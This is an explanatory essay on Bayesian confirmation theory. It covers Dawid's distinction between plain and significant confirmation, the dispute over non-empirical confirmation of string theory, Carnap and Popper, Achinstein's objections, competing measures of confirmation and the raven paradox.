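# Plain and significant confirmation: when a rise in a theory's probability matters for choosing theories

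## What Bayesians mean when they say evidence confirms a theory

Evidence plainly confirms a theory if it raises the theory's probability at all, and significantly confirms it if it can raise even a low probability to a substantial one. The philosopher of science Richard Dawid (2017) drew this distinction between plain and significant confirmation in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, while defending the idea that physicists can have good reason to trust a theory before any experiment has tested it. His main case was string theory, a proposed unified theory of all the forces of nature.

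Both terms rely on Bayesian confirmation theory, the dominant account of evidence among philosophers of science. Bayesians use "confirm" in a technical sense that is far weaker than the everyday one, and much of the dispute over Dawid's work began with this difference.

### Degrees of belief

Belief comes in degrees. A person may be almost certain of one thing and only fairly confident of another. Bayesians measure the strength of a belief with a number between 0 and 1, called a credence, and hold that a rational person's credences obey the rules of probability.

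One argument for this uses bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes someone who gives a claim a probability of 0.75 and its denial a probability of 0.30, which add up to more than 1. If she bets accordingly, she will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she loses $5 either way. Some Bayesians think a rule about belief needs a less practical justification, and argue instead that incoherent credences are always less accurate than some coherent alternative.

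Two people can both obey the rules of probability and still give the same theory very different probabilities, so "the probability of string theory" always means its probability for a particular person, given what that person knows.

A person's prior is the probability they give a hypothesis before taking a piece of evidence into account, and their posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Bayesians get from the prior to the posterior by a rule called conditionalization. They assign zero probability to every possibility that the evidence rules out, then scale up the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they again sum to 1.

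General relativity, for example, entails that the Sun bends passing starlight, an effect that Arthur Eddington's expeditions observed during the eclipse of 1919. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an astronomer beforehand gives a probability of 0.2 to the theory being true, 0.2 to the theory being false and light bending anyway, and 0.6 to light not bending at all. The observation rules out the last possibility. The other two started out equal and the evidence fits both equally well, so each rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

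### Bayes' theorem and the Bayes factor

Bayes' theorem does the same calculation in general form. Write P(H|E) for the probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E. Then:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior and P(H|E) the posterior. Statisticians call P(E|H) the likelihood, a name that misleads many beginners, since it is a probability of the evidence and says how strongly the hypothesis predicts it. The denominator covers both ways in which the evidence might come about:

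P(E) = P(E|H) × P(H) + P(E|not-H) × P(not-H)

A second version of the theorem uses odds, the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability that it is false. A racehorse at 7 to 5 to win has a probability of 7/12. In odds form the theorem becomes a single multiplication:

P(H|E) / P(not-H|E) = [P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)] × P(H) / P(not-H)

The term in square brackets is the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds.

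The standard example comes from medical testing. Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, use mammograms with round figures. Of the women screened, 1% have breast cancer. The test is positive for 90% of the women who have the disease (its sensitivity) and for 9% of those who do not. If a woman tests positive, how probable is it that she has breast cancer?

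The Bayes factor is 90% divided by 9%, which is 10. Multiplying her prior odds of 1 to 99 by 10 gives posterior odds of 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%, so she is still very probably healthy. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 9 of those test positive. Of the 990 healthy women, about 89 also test positive. So only 9 of the 98 women who test positive have cancer.

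### The definition of plain confirmation

Evidence E confirms a hypothesis H, in the Bayesian sense, if and only if

P(H|E) > P(H)

Evidence plainly confirms a theory when it raises the theory's probability. Many authors call this incremental confirmation. The positive mammogram plainly confirms that the woman has cancer, because it raises the probability from 1% to 9%. Philosophers have also used "confirmation" for evidence that leaves a hypothesis's probability above some threshold of at least one half. This is absolute confirmation, and the mammogram doesn't provide it because 9% is below one half.

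The definition has an equivalent that is often easier to check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains that E raises the probability of H exactly when E is more probable if H is true than if H is false, which means the Bayes factor is above 1. H need not make E probable. If E has a 2% chance of occurring when H is true and a 1% chance when H is false, E still raises the probability of H.

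It also follows that if E confirms H, the absence of E counts against H. Of the 1,000 women, 902 test negative, of whom one has cancer, so a negative result lowers the probability from 1% to about 0.1%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) cites a forensic psychiatrist who takes a child's report of abuse as confirming a father's guilt, and who would have taken a denial as confirming it too, on the theory that violence had frightened the child into silence. The Bayesian definition rules out this familiar mistake, because at most one of the two answers can confirm the father's guilt.

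### Why the direction does not depend on the prior

People who start with different priors will end with different posteriors. They will nevertheless agree on whether the probability went up, as long as they agree on the likelihoods. To see this, write p for the prior, a for P(E|H) and b for P(E|not-H). Subtracting the prior from the posterior gives

P(H|E) − P(H) = p(1 − p)(a − b) / [pa + (1 − p)b]

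The denominator is P(E), which is positive, and p(1 − p) is positive for any prior p strictly between 0 and 1. So for any such prior, the change has the same sign as a − b, though it may be tiny. For a woman whose prior for the disease was one in a million, the positive test raises the probability to about one in a hundred thousand. Evidence of this kind can't change priors of exactly 0 or 1, which Dawid calls dogmatic.

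Philosophers have long argued about whether successful physical theories are true, and some of the best are known to be only approximations. Much of the definition's appeal is that a Bayesian who shares these doubts can assign a theory a tiny prior probability and still agree with everyone else that an experiment counted in its favour.

The proviso about the likelihoods matters more for physics than for medicine. A laboratory can measure how often a test comes out positive in healthy people. For a fundamental theory, however, "not-H" covers every rival, including those nobody has thought of, and P(E|not-H) is an average over them, weighted by their probabilities. People who weight the rivals differently may disagree about that average, and so about whether E confirms the theory. The problem arises even in simple cases. After seeing a hundred ravens, all black, one should be more confident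 that the next will be black under some priors but not under others, even though all these priors obey every rule of probability.

### Evidence that a theory entails

That problem disappears when the theory logically entails the evidence. P(E|H) is then 1, and no rival, however one weights it, can make the evidence more probable than that. Bayes' theorem shrinks to

P(H|E) = P(H) / P(E)

Dividing a nonzero prior by P(E) gives a larger posterior whenever P(E) is below 1. Every correct prediction of this kind therefore confirms the theory for anyone who was not already certain about the theory or the outcome. Dawid explains that the measurement sets the probability of every theory that conflicts with the result to zero, including theories no one has thought of, and the remaining theories share the probability that the eliminated ones had.

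The formula also shows why a theory gains more when a surprising prediction comes true. The astronomer in the eclipse example gave light-bending a total probability of 0.4, so observing it raised the theory's probability from 0.2 to 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. If she had been 80% sure in advance that light would bend, the same observation would have raised it only to 0.25. If she had been certain, P(E) would have been 1 and the theory would have gained nothing.

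Evidence that already has probability 1 cannot raise a theory's probability, which is awkward for Bayesians. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit before Einstein explained it with general relativity, yet physicists count the explanation among the theory's great successes. Some Bayesians reply that the theory was confirmed by the discovery that it entails the anomaly, which scientists had not known before. Critics object that Mercury's motion itself was supposed to support the theory. Other Bayesians consider what a scientist's credences would have been if she had not known about the anomaly. The dispute over old evidence is still open, but it concerns which probabilities to use in the definition of confirmation, not how to calculate with them.

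### The quarrel over the word

Physicists often use "confirmed" in a much stronger sense, to mean that experiments have established a theory beyond reasonable doubt, at least within some range of conditions. Dawid calls this conclusive confirmation. The Higgs particle is confirmed in this sense, but string theory is not.

In his 2013 book *String Theory and the Scientific Method*, Dawid argued that string theory had gained support from what he called non-empirical confirmation. He meant confirmation by evidence of a kind that the theory does not predict, such as the observation that physicists have searched hard for alternatives without finding any. Philosophers take the phrase to mean that such observations raise the theory's probability, but to many physicists it sounded like a claim that a theory could be established without experiments.

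The applied mathematician George Ellis and the physicist Joe Silk attacked the idea in *Nature*, partly in reaction to Dawid's book, according to Quanta Magazine's *A Fight for the Soul of Science* (2015). *Defend the integrity of physics* (Ellis and Silk 2014) does not use the phrase "non-empirical confirmation", though Dawid later counted them among its critics. They complained that Dawid counts any gain in a theory's probability as confirmation, even one that rests on theoretical considerations alone, and called this "moving the goalposts". They also took him to conclude that string theory "should be taken to be valid". Dawid denies this, and it does not follow from a rise in probability. But part of their objection does not depend on the word "confirmation". They held that belief in a theory should grow when observations support it, and that having found no alternative is poor evidence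 that none exists.

The physicist Carlo Rovelli, a founder of loop quantum gravity, which competes with string theory, criticized this use of the word "confirms". In *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, Rovelli (2016) pointed out that, in Bayesian language, seeing one Chinese person in Piccadilly Circus "confirms" that most Londoners are Chinese. The example is fair, because such an encounter is more probable if most Londoners are Chinese than if they are not, so it does raise the probability, though by too little to matter. Rovelli charged that some string theorists had been happy to hear that their theory had plenty of confirmation, and that Dawid had done little to clear up the ambiguity.

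Rovelli's deeper complaint was that a smooth scale of credences from "speculative" to "established" hides a divide that science depends on, between theories people trust with their lives and theories they would not trust with their savings. To show how far apart the two are, he translated the 5-sigma evidence for the Higgs particle into a degree of belief of 99.9999%. That translation is a mistake. A 5-sigma result means that data so extreme would be very rare if there were no particle. In the mammogram example, a positive test is likewise fairly rare (9%) in a healthy woman, but it does not follow that a woman who tests positive has a 91% chance of being ill. The divide Rovelli describes is still real, and a reader told only that some evidence "confirms" a theory cannot tell which side the theory is on.

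Dawid conceded the point about language, which he blamed on an unfortunate mismatch between the two fields. He said that non-empirical confirmation is not conclusive confirmation, and invited uncomfortable readers to substitute "non-empirical theory assessment". He added that no field of science has ever seen a case of conclusive non-empirical confirmation and that he does not expect one in physics. In *Non-Empirical But Scientific* (2017), a letter in *Inference* answering Ellis, he wrote that empirical confirmation would always remain the ultimate test, but that there is plenty of room between having established a theory and having no idea of its chances. Ellis called the letter careful and reasoned but kept his doubts about the multiverse, the hypothesis that there are other universes we cannot observe. By *Meta-Empirical Confirmation* (2020), Dawid had replaced "non-empirical" with "meta-empirical"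 but still used the word "confirmation".

The clarification removes one misunderstanding but weakens the claim. If "confirms" means only "makes more probable", then showing that an argument confirms string theory shows very little, since the man in Piccadilly Circus can also claim confirmation for his theory about Londoners. Dawid accepts this and calls the bare claim too weak to be interesting. The philosopher Tushar Menon objects on the same grounds that Dawid needs confirmation that is more than negligible and has not shown that he has it. Both agree that a real rise in probability may not matter, but they disagree about when it does.

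## Raising a probability and making it high

Philosophers of science knew long before Dawid that evidence can make a theory more probable without making it probable. Rudolf Carnap called a hypothesis firm if it is highly probable given the evidence, and he spoke of an increase in firmness when new evidence raises its probability.

To "confirm" a theory can mean to raise its probability or to make it high. Salmon's *Confirmation and Relevance* illustrates this with the special theory of relativity. Someone who calls that theory confirmed may mean that it is almost certain, or only that a particular result has left it better supported than before.

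### Popper's die

Carnap blurred the difference in the first edition of his *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), which offered three concepts of confirmation: a yes-or-no concept ("e confirms h"), a comparative one ("e confirms h more than e′ confirms h′") and a numerical one ("the degree of confirmation of h on e is u"). The yes-or-no concept was about a rise in probability, while the other two were about how high the probability was. This is easy to miss because the three look like one idea at three levels of precision, as "warm", "warmer" and "20 degrees" do.

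Karl Popper, who denied that evidence ever makes a scientific theory probable, argued in a 1954 article that equating degree of confirmation with probability is a serious error. According to Michalos, in *The Popper-Carnap Controversy*, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel answered a few months later that the problem was merely "verbal", and Popper replied at once with further objections. Popper considered the issue very important. Vincent (1963), in *Corroboration and Probability*, quotes his claim to have given "a mathematical refutation" of every theory of induction that equates the two, and his list of those who made the error, including John Maynard Keynes, Harold Jeffreys, Hans Reichenbach and Rudolf Carnap.

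His best-known example uses a fair die. Before the throw, the probability of a six is 1/6 and the probability of not getting a six is 5/6. Suppose we then learn that the number is even. One of the three even numbers is a six, so the probability of "six" rises to 1/3 and the probability of "not six" falls to 2/3. The information supports "six" and undermines "not six", but "not six" is still twice as probable. Popper argued that if degree of confirmation is simply probability, the disconfirmed statement has a higher degree of confirmation than the confirmed one.

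That would be a contradiction if "confirm" had one meaning throughout. Salmon replies that the contradiction disappears once the two meanings are distinguished. The information raises the probability of a six and lowers the probability of anything else, but a six is still less probable than not. This is consistent because a probability can rise and still be lower than one that has fallen. Popper had found a fault in Carnap's wording, but no inconsistency in Carnap's system, which has one quantity for the level of a probability and another for the change.

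Carnap admitted the unclarity in the preface to the second edition of 1962, and replaced his three concepts with six. Three concern firmness. A hypothesis h is firm on evidence e if its probability c(h,e) exceeds some fixed number b, one hypothesis can be firmer than another, and the degree of firmness is c(h,e) itself. The other three concern the increase in firmness, which he measured by a difference:

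D(h,i) = c(h,i) − c(h,t)

Here i is the new evidence and t is a tautology, a statement that is always true, so c(h,t) is the probability of h before any evidence. Evidence makes h firmer if D is above zero. In Popper's example, the degree of firmness is 1/3 for "six" and 2/3 for "not six", while D is +1/6 for "six" and −1/6 for "not six", so the two measures rank the hypotheses in opposite orders.

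### The modern definitions

Later authors mostly speak of absolute and incremental confirmation instead. Brössel and Huber (2014), in *Bayesian Confirmation*, define both relative to background assumptions B and a probability function Pr, which usually represents a person's degrees of belief. Evidence E absolutely confirms a hypothesis H if and only if

Pr(H | E ∩ B) > r, where r is at least 1/2 and less than 1

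Incremental confirmation is Dawid's plain confirmation with the background B written out: Pr(H | E ∩ B) > Pr(H | B), where E ∩ B means that E and B both hold. Whether E confirms H can depend on B. Maher (2005), in *Confirmation Theory*, considers a coin that lands heads on its first toss. The toss confirms that the coin has two heads if one already knows that both sides are the same, but not if one knows that the coin is normal.

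The threshold r must be at least one half so that evidence cannot absolutely confirm two incompatible hypotheses, since their probabilities cannot both exceed one half. With a threshold of 0.4, evidence that left H at exactly 0.5 would absolutely confirm both H and its negation. How high to set r beyond this minimum is a matter of choice. Salmon wanted a number close to 1, while others accept "more probable than not". Any threshold below 1 runs into the lottery paradox, since each ticket in a large enough lottery will very probably lose, although one must win.

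Popper's die example shows that neither kind of confirmation implies the other. In every row below, the evidence is that the number rolled is even, and the threshold is one half.

| Hypothesis | Before | After | Incremental confirmation | Absolute confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 1/6 | 1/3 | yes | no |
| Four or more | 1/2 | 2/3 | yes | yes |
| Not six | 5/6 | 2/3 | no, the probability falls | yes |
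| Four or less | 2/3 | 2/3 | no, nothing changes | yes |
| Three or less | 1/2 | 1/3 | no, the probability falls | no |

Evidence can raise a hypothesis's probability and still leave it extremely low. Maher gives the example of the hypothesis that a fair coin will land heads a thousand times in a row. If the first toss lands heads, the probability of the whole run doubles from about one in 10^301 to about two in 10^301.

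Repeated successes do not always make a theory highly probable either. Salmon notes that evidence might keep confirming a hypothesis while its probability only approaches a modest limit such as 1/4. Suppose four rival theories predict the same result in every possible experiment, and each has a prior of 0.1. The remaining 0.6 goes to the hypothesis that each result is a matter of chance, with even odds. After one successful prediction each theory has a probability of 0.14, after three 0.21, and after ten just under 0.25. Every further success confirms all four theories, but none of them can ever reach 0.25.

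Some philosophers, Keynes among them, have taken confirmation to mean what Carnap called firmness, a high probability. On that view, a result that lowers a theory's probability from 0.99 to 0.9 still confirms it. The statistician I. J. Good objected to this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. Sprenger's *Confirmation and Induction* makes the same objection and adds a historical case. In the first years after Einstein published general relativity, many physicists found it too strange to believe, yet they agreed that the bending of starlight and the motion of Mercury had confirmed it well. Their use of the word fits a rise in probability rather than a high probability. Sprenger also cites experiments by Katya Tentori and colleagues, in which ordinary people's judgments of how far evidence confirms a hypothesis tracked the change in its probability and could differ from its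 final probability.

Maher thinks that neither definition captures ordinary speech. In everyday use, calling something confirmation seems to require both some rise in probability and a fairly high resulting probability. Nobody would say that one toss landing heads confirms a run of a thousand heads, although it makes that run slightly more probable. Nor would anyone say that rain confirms that triangles have three sides, since that statement has the highest possible probability whether or not it rains.

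### What follows from a confirmed theory

The choice affects what one may infer. In a classic 1945 paper, the philosopher Carl Hempel laid down rules that any account of confirmation should obey. One was that evidence for a hypothesis is also evidence for everything that follows from it. Another was that the same evidence never confirms two incompatible hypotheses. Both rules hold for absolute confirmation. The first holds because a consequence of a hypothesis is at least as probable as the hypothesis, so if the hypothesis is above the threshold, the consequence is too.

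Both rules fail for incremental confirmation. "The die shows six" entails "the die shows six or an odd number". Learning that the number is even raises the probability of the first statement from 1/6 to 1/3 but lowers the probability of the second from 2/3 to 1/3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with incompatible hypotheses, in which a patient has an infection of unknown origin. If antibiotics fail, bacteria become a less likely cause, and the failure supports each of several viral diagnoses, even though at most one of them can be right.

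Hempel also held that a black raven confirms the claim that all ravens are black. That is plausible only if "confirms" means "raises the probability of", since one bird can hardly make such a claim probable. Carnap concluded that Hempel had been following two different concepts without noticing. The same mistake is easy to make with a physical theory, because an observation can confirm the theory in the incremental sense without confirming its other predictions.

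Two pieces of evidence can each raise a hypothesis's probability but lower it when combined. Salmon retells Carnap's example of a chess tournament with ten players, each equally likely to win. Five are men and five are women, so the probability that a man wins is 1/2. Three of the five local players are men, and so are three of the five juniors. Learning either that a local player won or that a junior won therefore raises the probability that a man won to 3/5. But only one of the three local juniors is a man, so someone who learns both facts should lower the probability to 1/3. Similarly, two laboratories could each report a result that confirms a hypothesis, while the two results together count against it.

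### Arguments for the existence of God

Philosophers of religion draw a similar distinction. In *The Existence of God* (1979), Richard Swinburne distinguishes two kinds of good inductive argument. The premises of a C-inductive argument (C for "confirm") add to the probability of the conclusion, while those of a P-inductive argument (P for "probable") make the conclusion more probable than not. He holds that several traditional arguments for God's existence, such as those from the existence of the universe and from its order, are good C-inductive arguments. He argues that the evidence as a whole, including reports of religious experience, makes God's existence more probable than not, and he does not rely on any single argument to show this.

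Whether small gains add up to a high probability depends on the starting probability and the strength of the arguments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person gives theism a probability of 5% and then accepts three arguments, each with a Bayes factor of 4. The first raises the probability to about 17%, the second to 46% and the third to 77%. None of the three alone would have raised it above one half. An atheist who started at 0.1% and accepted all three arguments at the same strength would end at about 6%, so he could grant Swinburne every C-inductive argument and remain an atheist.

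Multiplying the factors also assumes that each argument is as strong after the earlier ones are taken into account as it is alone, and the chess tournament shows that this can be false. Swinburne guards against this error by treating the premises of earlier arguments as background when he assesses later ones. The factor of 4 for the third argument must then be calculated with the premises of the first two taken as given.

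### Achinstein's counterexamples

Peter Achinstein, a philosopher of science, thinks neither of Carnap's two concepts captures what scientists mean by evidence. Suppose a champion swimmer in excellent health spent Wednesday morning training in the pool. Being in the water makes drowning more likely, so the news of his training raises the probability that he drowned that day, perhaps from one in ten million to one in a million. Achinstein denies that this news is evidence that he drowned, and concludes that a fact can raise a hypothesis's probability without being evidence for it.

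A high probability is not enough either. Given that a man eats a certain breakfast cereal, the probability that he will not become pregnant is practically 1, but the fact that he eats it doesn't support that conclusion.

Achinstein starts from the premise that scientists want evidence because it "gives a good reason to believe" a hypothesis (*The Book of Evidence*, quoted in Kenna (2011), *In Defense of Positive Relevance*). He holds that nothing can be a good reason to believe a hypothesis that remains less probable than its negation. On this view, someone who buys one ticket in a million-ticket lottery does not gain even a weak reason to expect to win.

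His own account, in Maher's simplified version, has two conditions. E is evidence for H if H is probable given E and if, supposing both are true, an explanatory connection between them is also probable. H may explain E, as a virus explains a fever. E may explain H, as heavy smoking explains a later cancer. Or something else may explain both, as falling air pressure explains the barometer reading and the storm. The swimmer's training fails the first condition because he almost certainly did not drown. The cereal meets the first condition but fails the second, because the man's breakfast has nothing to do with his not being pregnant.

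Bayesians can agree with Achinstein about the cereal, which is not evidence on the incremental definition because it leaves the probability unchanged. The swimmer is a harder case. Many Bayesians accept that his training is evidence that he drowned, though almost worthless evidence. This sounds less strange when we consider the opposite case. If his family had learned that he stayed away from water all day, they could rightly have taken this as a reason to think he had not drowned. If staying away from water counts against drowning, then going in must count at least slightly in its favour.

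Kenna proposes calling evidence "good" if it makes a hypothesis believable and "some" evidence if it raises the probability at all. He argues that a threshold fits badly with how evidence builds up. Mercury's orbit reduced confidence in Newton's mechanics long before anyone gave the theory up, and exploratory studies too weak to settle a question still help people decide where research money should go. The same problem arises with the three arguments that took a person from 5% to 77%. If evidence counts only when it leaves a hypothesis above one half, the first two arguments were not evidence when she met them, although without them the third would have left her at 17%.

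Kenna's other argument is less convincing. He reasons that buying a lottery ticket must be evidence for winning, evidence against it, or irrelevant to it. It is plainly not evidence against winning, and it is not as irrelevant as the fact that Chianti comes from Tuscany, so it must be evidence for winning. But Achinstein can reply that a fact may affect how probable something is without being a reason to believe it, which is the point in dispute. Kenna also treats the purchase as raising the probability of winning from exactly 0, which no evidence can do, but his argument would work equally well with any tiny starting value.

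Achinstein also objects that the Bayesian definition lets one fact confirm both a hypothesis and its opposite. He argues that learning someone is tossing a coin raises the probability of both heads and tails. It does, but heads and tails are opposites only once a toss is certain. Kenna imagines a viewer watching a blank screen that will show either a coin toss or the roll of a die. The viewer treats the eight possible outcomes as equally likely. When a coin appears, the probability of heads rises from 1/8 to 1/2, and so does the probability of tails. The probability of the negation of heads, which includes tails and the six faces of the die, falls from 7/8 to 1/2. No evidence can raise the probabilities of both a statement and its negation, because they always add up to 1.

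### Must evidence raise the probability at all?

Requiring evidence both to raise the probability and to leave it high easily handles the swimmer and cereal examples. Roush (2004), in *Positive Relevance Defended*, points out that this requirement needs no appeal to explanation. To show that explanation is indispensable, Achinstein must therefore find evidence that does not raise a probability, and he offers two main cases.

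In the first example, the *New York Times* reports that Bill Clinton owns 999 of the 1,000 tickets in a fair lottery, and the *Washington Post* then reports the same. Achinstein holds that the second report is strong evidence that Clinton will win, although the probability was already 999/1000 after the first. Roush replies that the probability was lower than that, because newspapers make mistakes and the first report did not make it certain that Clinton owned the tickets. Suppose that a reader is 95% sure of the reports' claim after the first and 99.5% sure after the second, and that Clinton has almost no chance if the claim is wrong. The probability that he wins then rises from about 0.949 to 0.994. If both papers were known to be infallible, the second report would add nothing, but Kenna points out that there would then be no need to read it.

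In the second case, David takes a medicine at 10:00 that relieves his symptoms within two hours in 95% of cases. At 10:15 he takes another, which works in 90% of cases, has fewer side effects and completely blocks the first. His chance of relief by noon drops from 95% to 90%. Achinstein still counts taking the second medicine as evidence that David will recover, because it usually works and, if he does recover, it will be the reason.

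Roush imagines a worried friend who knows that David has taken the first dose. The friend is told that there is new evidence he will get better, and then that he has taken the second. She would be slightly more worried than before, and annoyed at the misleading announcement. Compared with no medicine, either dose alone is evidence that David will recover, and so are the two together. But once the friend knows about the first, the second is new evidence only about how he will recover, and it makes his recovery slightly less likely. Roush's verdict seems better than Achinstein's. Achinstein's example is persuasive because the second medicine would explain the recovery, but a good explanation of an outcome need not be a reason to expect it more than before.

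So neither case is a clear example of evidence that fails to raise a probability, and neither refutes the repaired definition. One weakness of the definition is that it counts evidence that raises a hypothesis's probability from 0.49 to 0.51, where the Bayes factor is less than 1.1, but excludes evidence that raises it from 0.001 to 0.4, where the Bayes factor is more than 600.

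## How large an increase is, and cases where it is tiny

Some rises in probability are hard to compare. Bayesians have proposed many measures of the degree of confirmation, and the most popular ones give different answers about, for example, whether evidence that raises a hypothesis's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 confirms it more than evidence that raises one from 0.5 to 0.6.

### Three ways to measure a rise

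The difference measure subtracts the prior from the posterior, as Carnap's D does. The ratio measure divides the posterior by the prior. The likelihood-ratio measure is the Bayes factor, P(E|H) / P(E|not-H).

Irrelevant evidence scores 0 on the difference measure and 1 on the ratio and the Bayes factor. Many authors take logarithms of the last two so that irrelevant evidence scores 0 on all three, but this does not change any ranking.

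| Change in probability | Difference | Ratio | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.009 | 10 | 10.1 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 0.09 | 1.1 | 11 |

Each measure puts a different row on top. The ratio measure favours improbable hypotheses, since nothing that starts at 0.9 can grow by a factor of more than 1.11. The difference measure favours hypotheses in the middle of the scale, which have room to rise and which moderate evidence can shift a long way. The Bayes factor is largest in the last row because it also reflects how much less probable it has become that the hypothesis is false:

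Bayes factor = [P(H|E) / P(H)] × [P(not-H) / P(not-H|E)]

In the last row, the probability of the hypothesis rises from 0.9 to 0.99, a factor of 1.1, while the probability that it is false falls from 0.1 to 0.01, a factor of 10. The odds of the hypothesis therefore rise by a factor of 1.1 × 10 = 11.

The positive mammogram has a Bayes factor of 10 for every woman, but the difference between her probabilities before and after the test depends on where she starts. It is about 0.08 for a woman who starts at 1%, about 0.41 for one who starts at 50%, and less than 0.00001 for one who starts at one in a million. So the same evidence can be strong by one measure and negligible by another. Evidence with a Bayes factor barely above 1 is weak by all three measures, because the ratio is even closer to 1 and the difference is at most a quarter of the amount by which the Bayes factor exceeds 1.

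The philosopher George Schlesinger tested the measures on two examples. In the first, experts put the chance that a certain type of aircraft will crash on a given flight at one in a billion, then raise it to one in a hundred after an inspection reveals a structural flaw. In the second, soldiers about to land in gliders behind enemy lines have a 26% chance of dying, and their commander announces that peculiar weather has raised it to 27%. The difference measure gives almost exactly 0.01 in both cases. Yet the inspection seems to support the prediction of a crash far more than the weather supports the prediction of a death. The ratio measure fits this judgment, giving 10 million for the aircraft and 1.04 for the gliders.

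José Zalabardo used the case to argue that the ratio measure is better than the difference measure. Roche, in *Confirmation, increase in probability, and partial discrimination*, replies by changing the soldiers' figures. Suppose that terrible weather raises a soldier's risk of dying from 1% to 99%, while the aircraft's risk rises as before. The weather now seems to have the larger effect. The difference measure gives that result, with 0.98 for the weather and 0.01 for the aircraft. But the ratio measure still gives the aircraft a much higher score, 10 million against 99, and so does the Bayes factor, at about 10 million against 9,801.

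Roche also imagines a deck of 10,000 cards, with 99 diamond face cards, one heart face card and 9,900 black cards that are not face cards. Someone draws a card at random and reports that it is a face card. The probability of a diamond rises from 0.0099 to 0.99, and the probability of a heart rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. The ratio measure is the same for both, since each probability grows a hundredfold, but most people would say that the report supports "diamond" much more. The Bayes factor is 9,901 for "diamond" and 101 for "heart".

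Roche concludes that the measures capture different senses of confirmation, which seems right. The difference and the ratio both measure how much a probability has grown, while the Bayes factor measures how well the evidence distinguishes a hypothesis from its negation. Suppose tests for two different diseases never miss a case, but the first gives a false alarm in 5% of healthy people and the second in 10%. The first test is better, even if its disease is already so probable in a given patient that a positive result barely raises that probability. A passenger deciding whether to board the aircraft needs to know the probability of a crash, whereas an engineer choosing an inspection method should look at the Bayes factor.

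Others argue that only one measure is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists defenders of the difference, of the Bayes factor, and of a fourth measure that divides the rise by the largest rise possible, giving 0.009, 0.2 and 0.9 for the three rows of the table. The choice depends on which of several reasonable-sounding principles one accepts. One principle is that evidence should lend a hypothesis the same support whether or not one has already learned something else that is independent of it, both given the hypothesis and given its negation. Only the Bayes factor and measures that rank cases in the same order satisfy this principle. The difference and ratio measures each satisfy a different principle, and no measure can satisfy more than one of the three.

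All of these measures also depend on what a person already believes. Huber (2005), in *Subjective Probabilities as Basis for Scientific Reasoning?*, describes a woman who is considering the hypothesis that all Scots wear kilts. She is 60% sure that her Scottish friend Stephen is wearing one when she looks without her glasses, and 90% sure when she looks with them on. Suppose she would give the hypothesis a probability of 0.1 if she were certain about the kilt. Without her glasses, she gives it 0.06, and certainty would add 0.04. With them on, she gives it 0.09, and certainty would add only 0.01. The surer she is of the evidence, the less it confirms the hypothesis by any of the three main measures. Huber finds this counterintuitive. This is a milder form of the problem of old evidence, because the measures count only what the evidence would still add.

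### Ravens and white shoes

The best-known example of a tiny increase comes from Hempel's raven paradox, which starts from two plausible principles. The first is that an object that is both F and G confirms the hypothesis that all Fs are Gs, so a black raven confirms that all ravens are black. The second is that evidence that confirms a hypothesis also confirms any logically equivalent one. "All ravens are black" is equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven". A white shoe is neither black nor a raven, so it confirms the latter statement and therefore also confirms that all ravens are black.

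W. V. Quine rejected the first principle for categories as miscellaneous as "non-raven". Hempel accepted the conclusion and thought it seems absurd only because people bring in extra knowledge. If we already know that an object is a shoe, we can learn nothing about ravens from its colour. Learning that an object we knew nothing about is neither black nor a raven is different. In *How Bayesian Confirmation Theory Handles the Paradox of the Ravens*, Fitelson and Hawthorne accept this distinction but point out that it cannot be drawn in Hempel's own theory of confirmation, where evidence that confirms a hypothesis by itself also confirms it given any further information. Bayesians can draw it by comparing the probability of the hypothesis before and after each piece of information.

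Most Bayesians also accept that the white shoe confirms the hypothesis, and add that it does so by a minute amount that people mistake for zero. To see how this works, suppose that someone draws an object at random from everything in the world, and makes these assumptions:

- One object in a million is a raven, whether or not all ravens are black.
- 90% of objects are not black, whether or not all ravens are black.
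- If the hypothesis is false, a tenth of ravens are some other colour.

| Object drawn | Probability if all ravens are black | Probability if not | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black raven | 0.000001 | 0.0000009 | 1.11 |
| Non-black raven | 0 | 0.0000001 | 0 |
| Non-black non-raven | 0.9 | 0.8999999 | 1.0000001 |
| Black non-raven | 0.099999 | 0.0999991 | 0.999999 |

The white shoe supports the hypothesis that all ravens are black because a non-black object might have turned out to be a raven, and this one did not. But so few non-black objects are ravens under either hypothesis that the chance of finding one was tiny. For someone who starts with a probability of 0.5, a black raven raises it to 0.526 and a white shoe raises it to about 0.50000003. The white shoe plainly confirms the hypothesis, but the increase is too small to matter.

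In the last row, a black shoe counts against the hypothesis about nine times as strongly as a white shoe counts in its favour. Several philosophers have found this embarrassing. Vranas (2003), in *Hempel's Raven Paradox*, sees no reason for embarrassment, since anyone who dismisses the white shoe's effect as negligible can do the same with the black shoe's.

### Is the increase really there?

Vranas himself objects to the second assumption, that the share of non-black objects is the same whether or not all ravens are black. Almost nobody had defended this assumption, and he proves that the standard answer needs it. Unless the hypothesis starts with a minute probability, the white shoe can raise that probability by a tiny amount only if the assumption is at least very nearly true.

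The white shoe's effect is very sensitive to the proportion of non-black objects a person expects. Suppose she expects 90% of objects to be non-black if the hypothesis is false, but only 89% if it is true. The Bayes factor of the white shoe falls to 0.99, so the shoe now counts against the hypothesis, about 100,000 times as strongly as it counted in favour before. If she expects 91% when the hypothesis is true, the shoe counts in favour by about as much. A difference of one object in ten million between the two expectations is enough to cancel the original effect.

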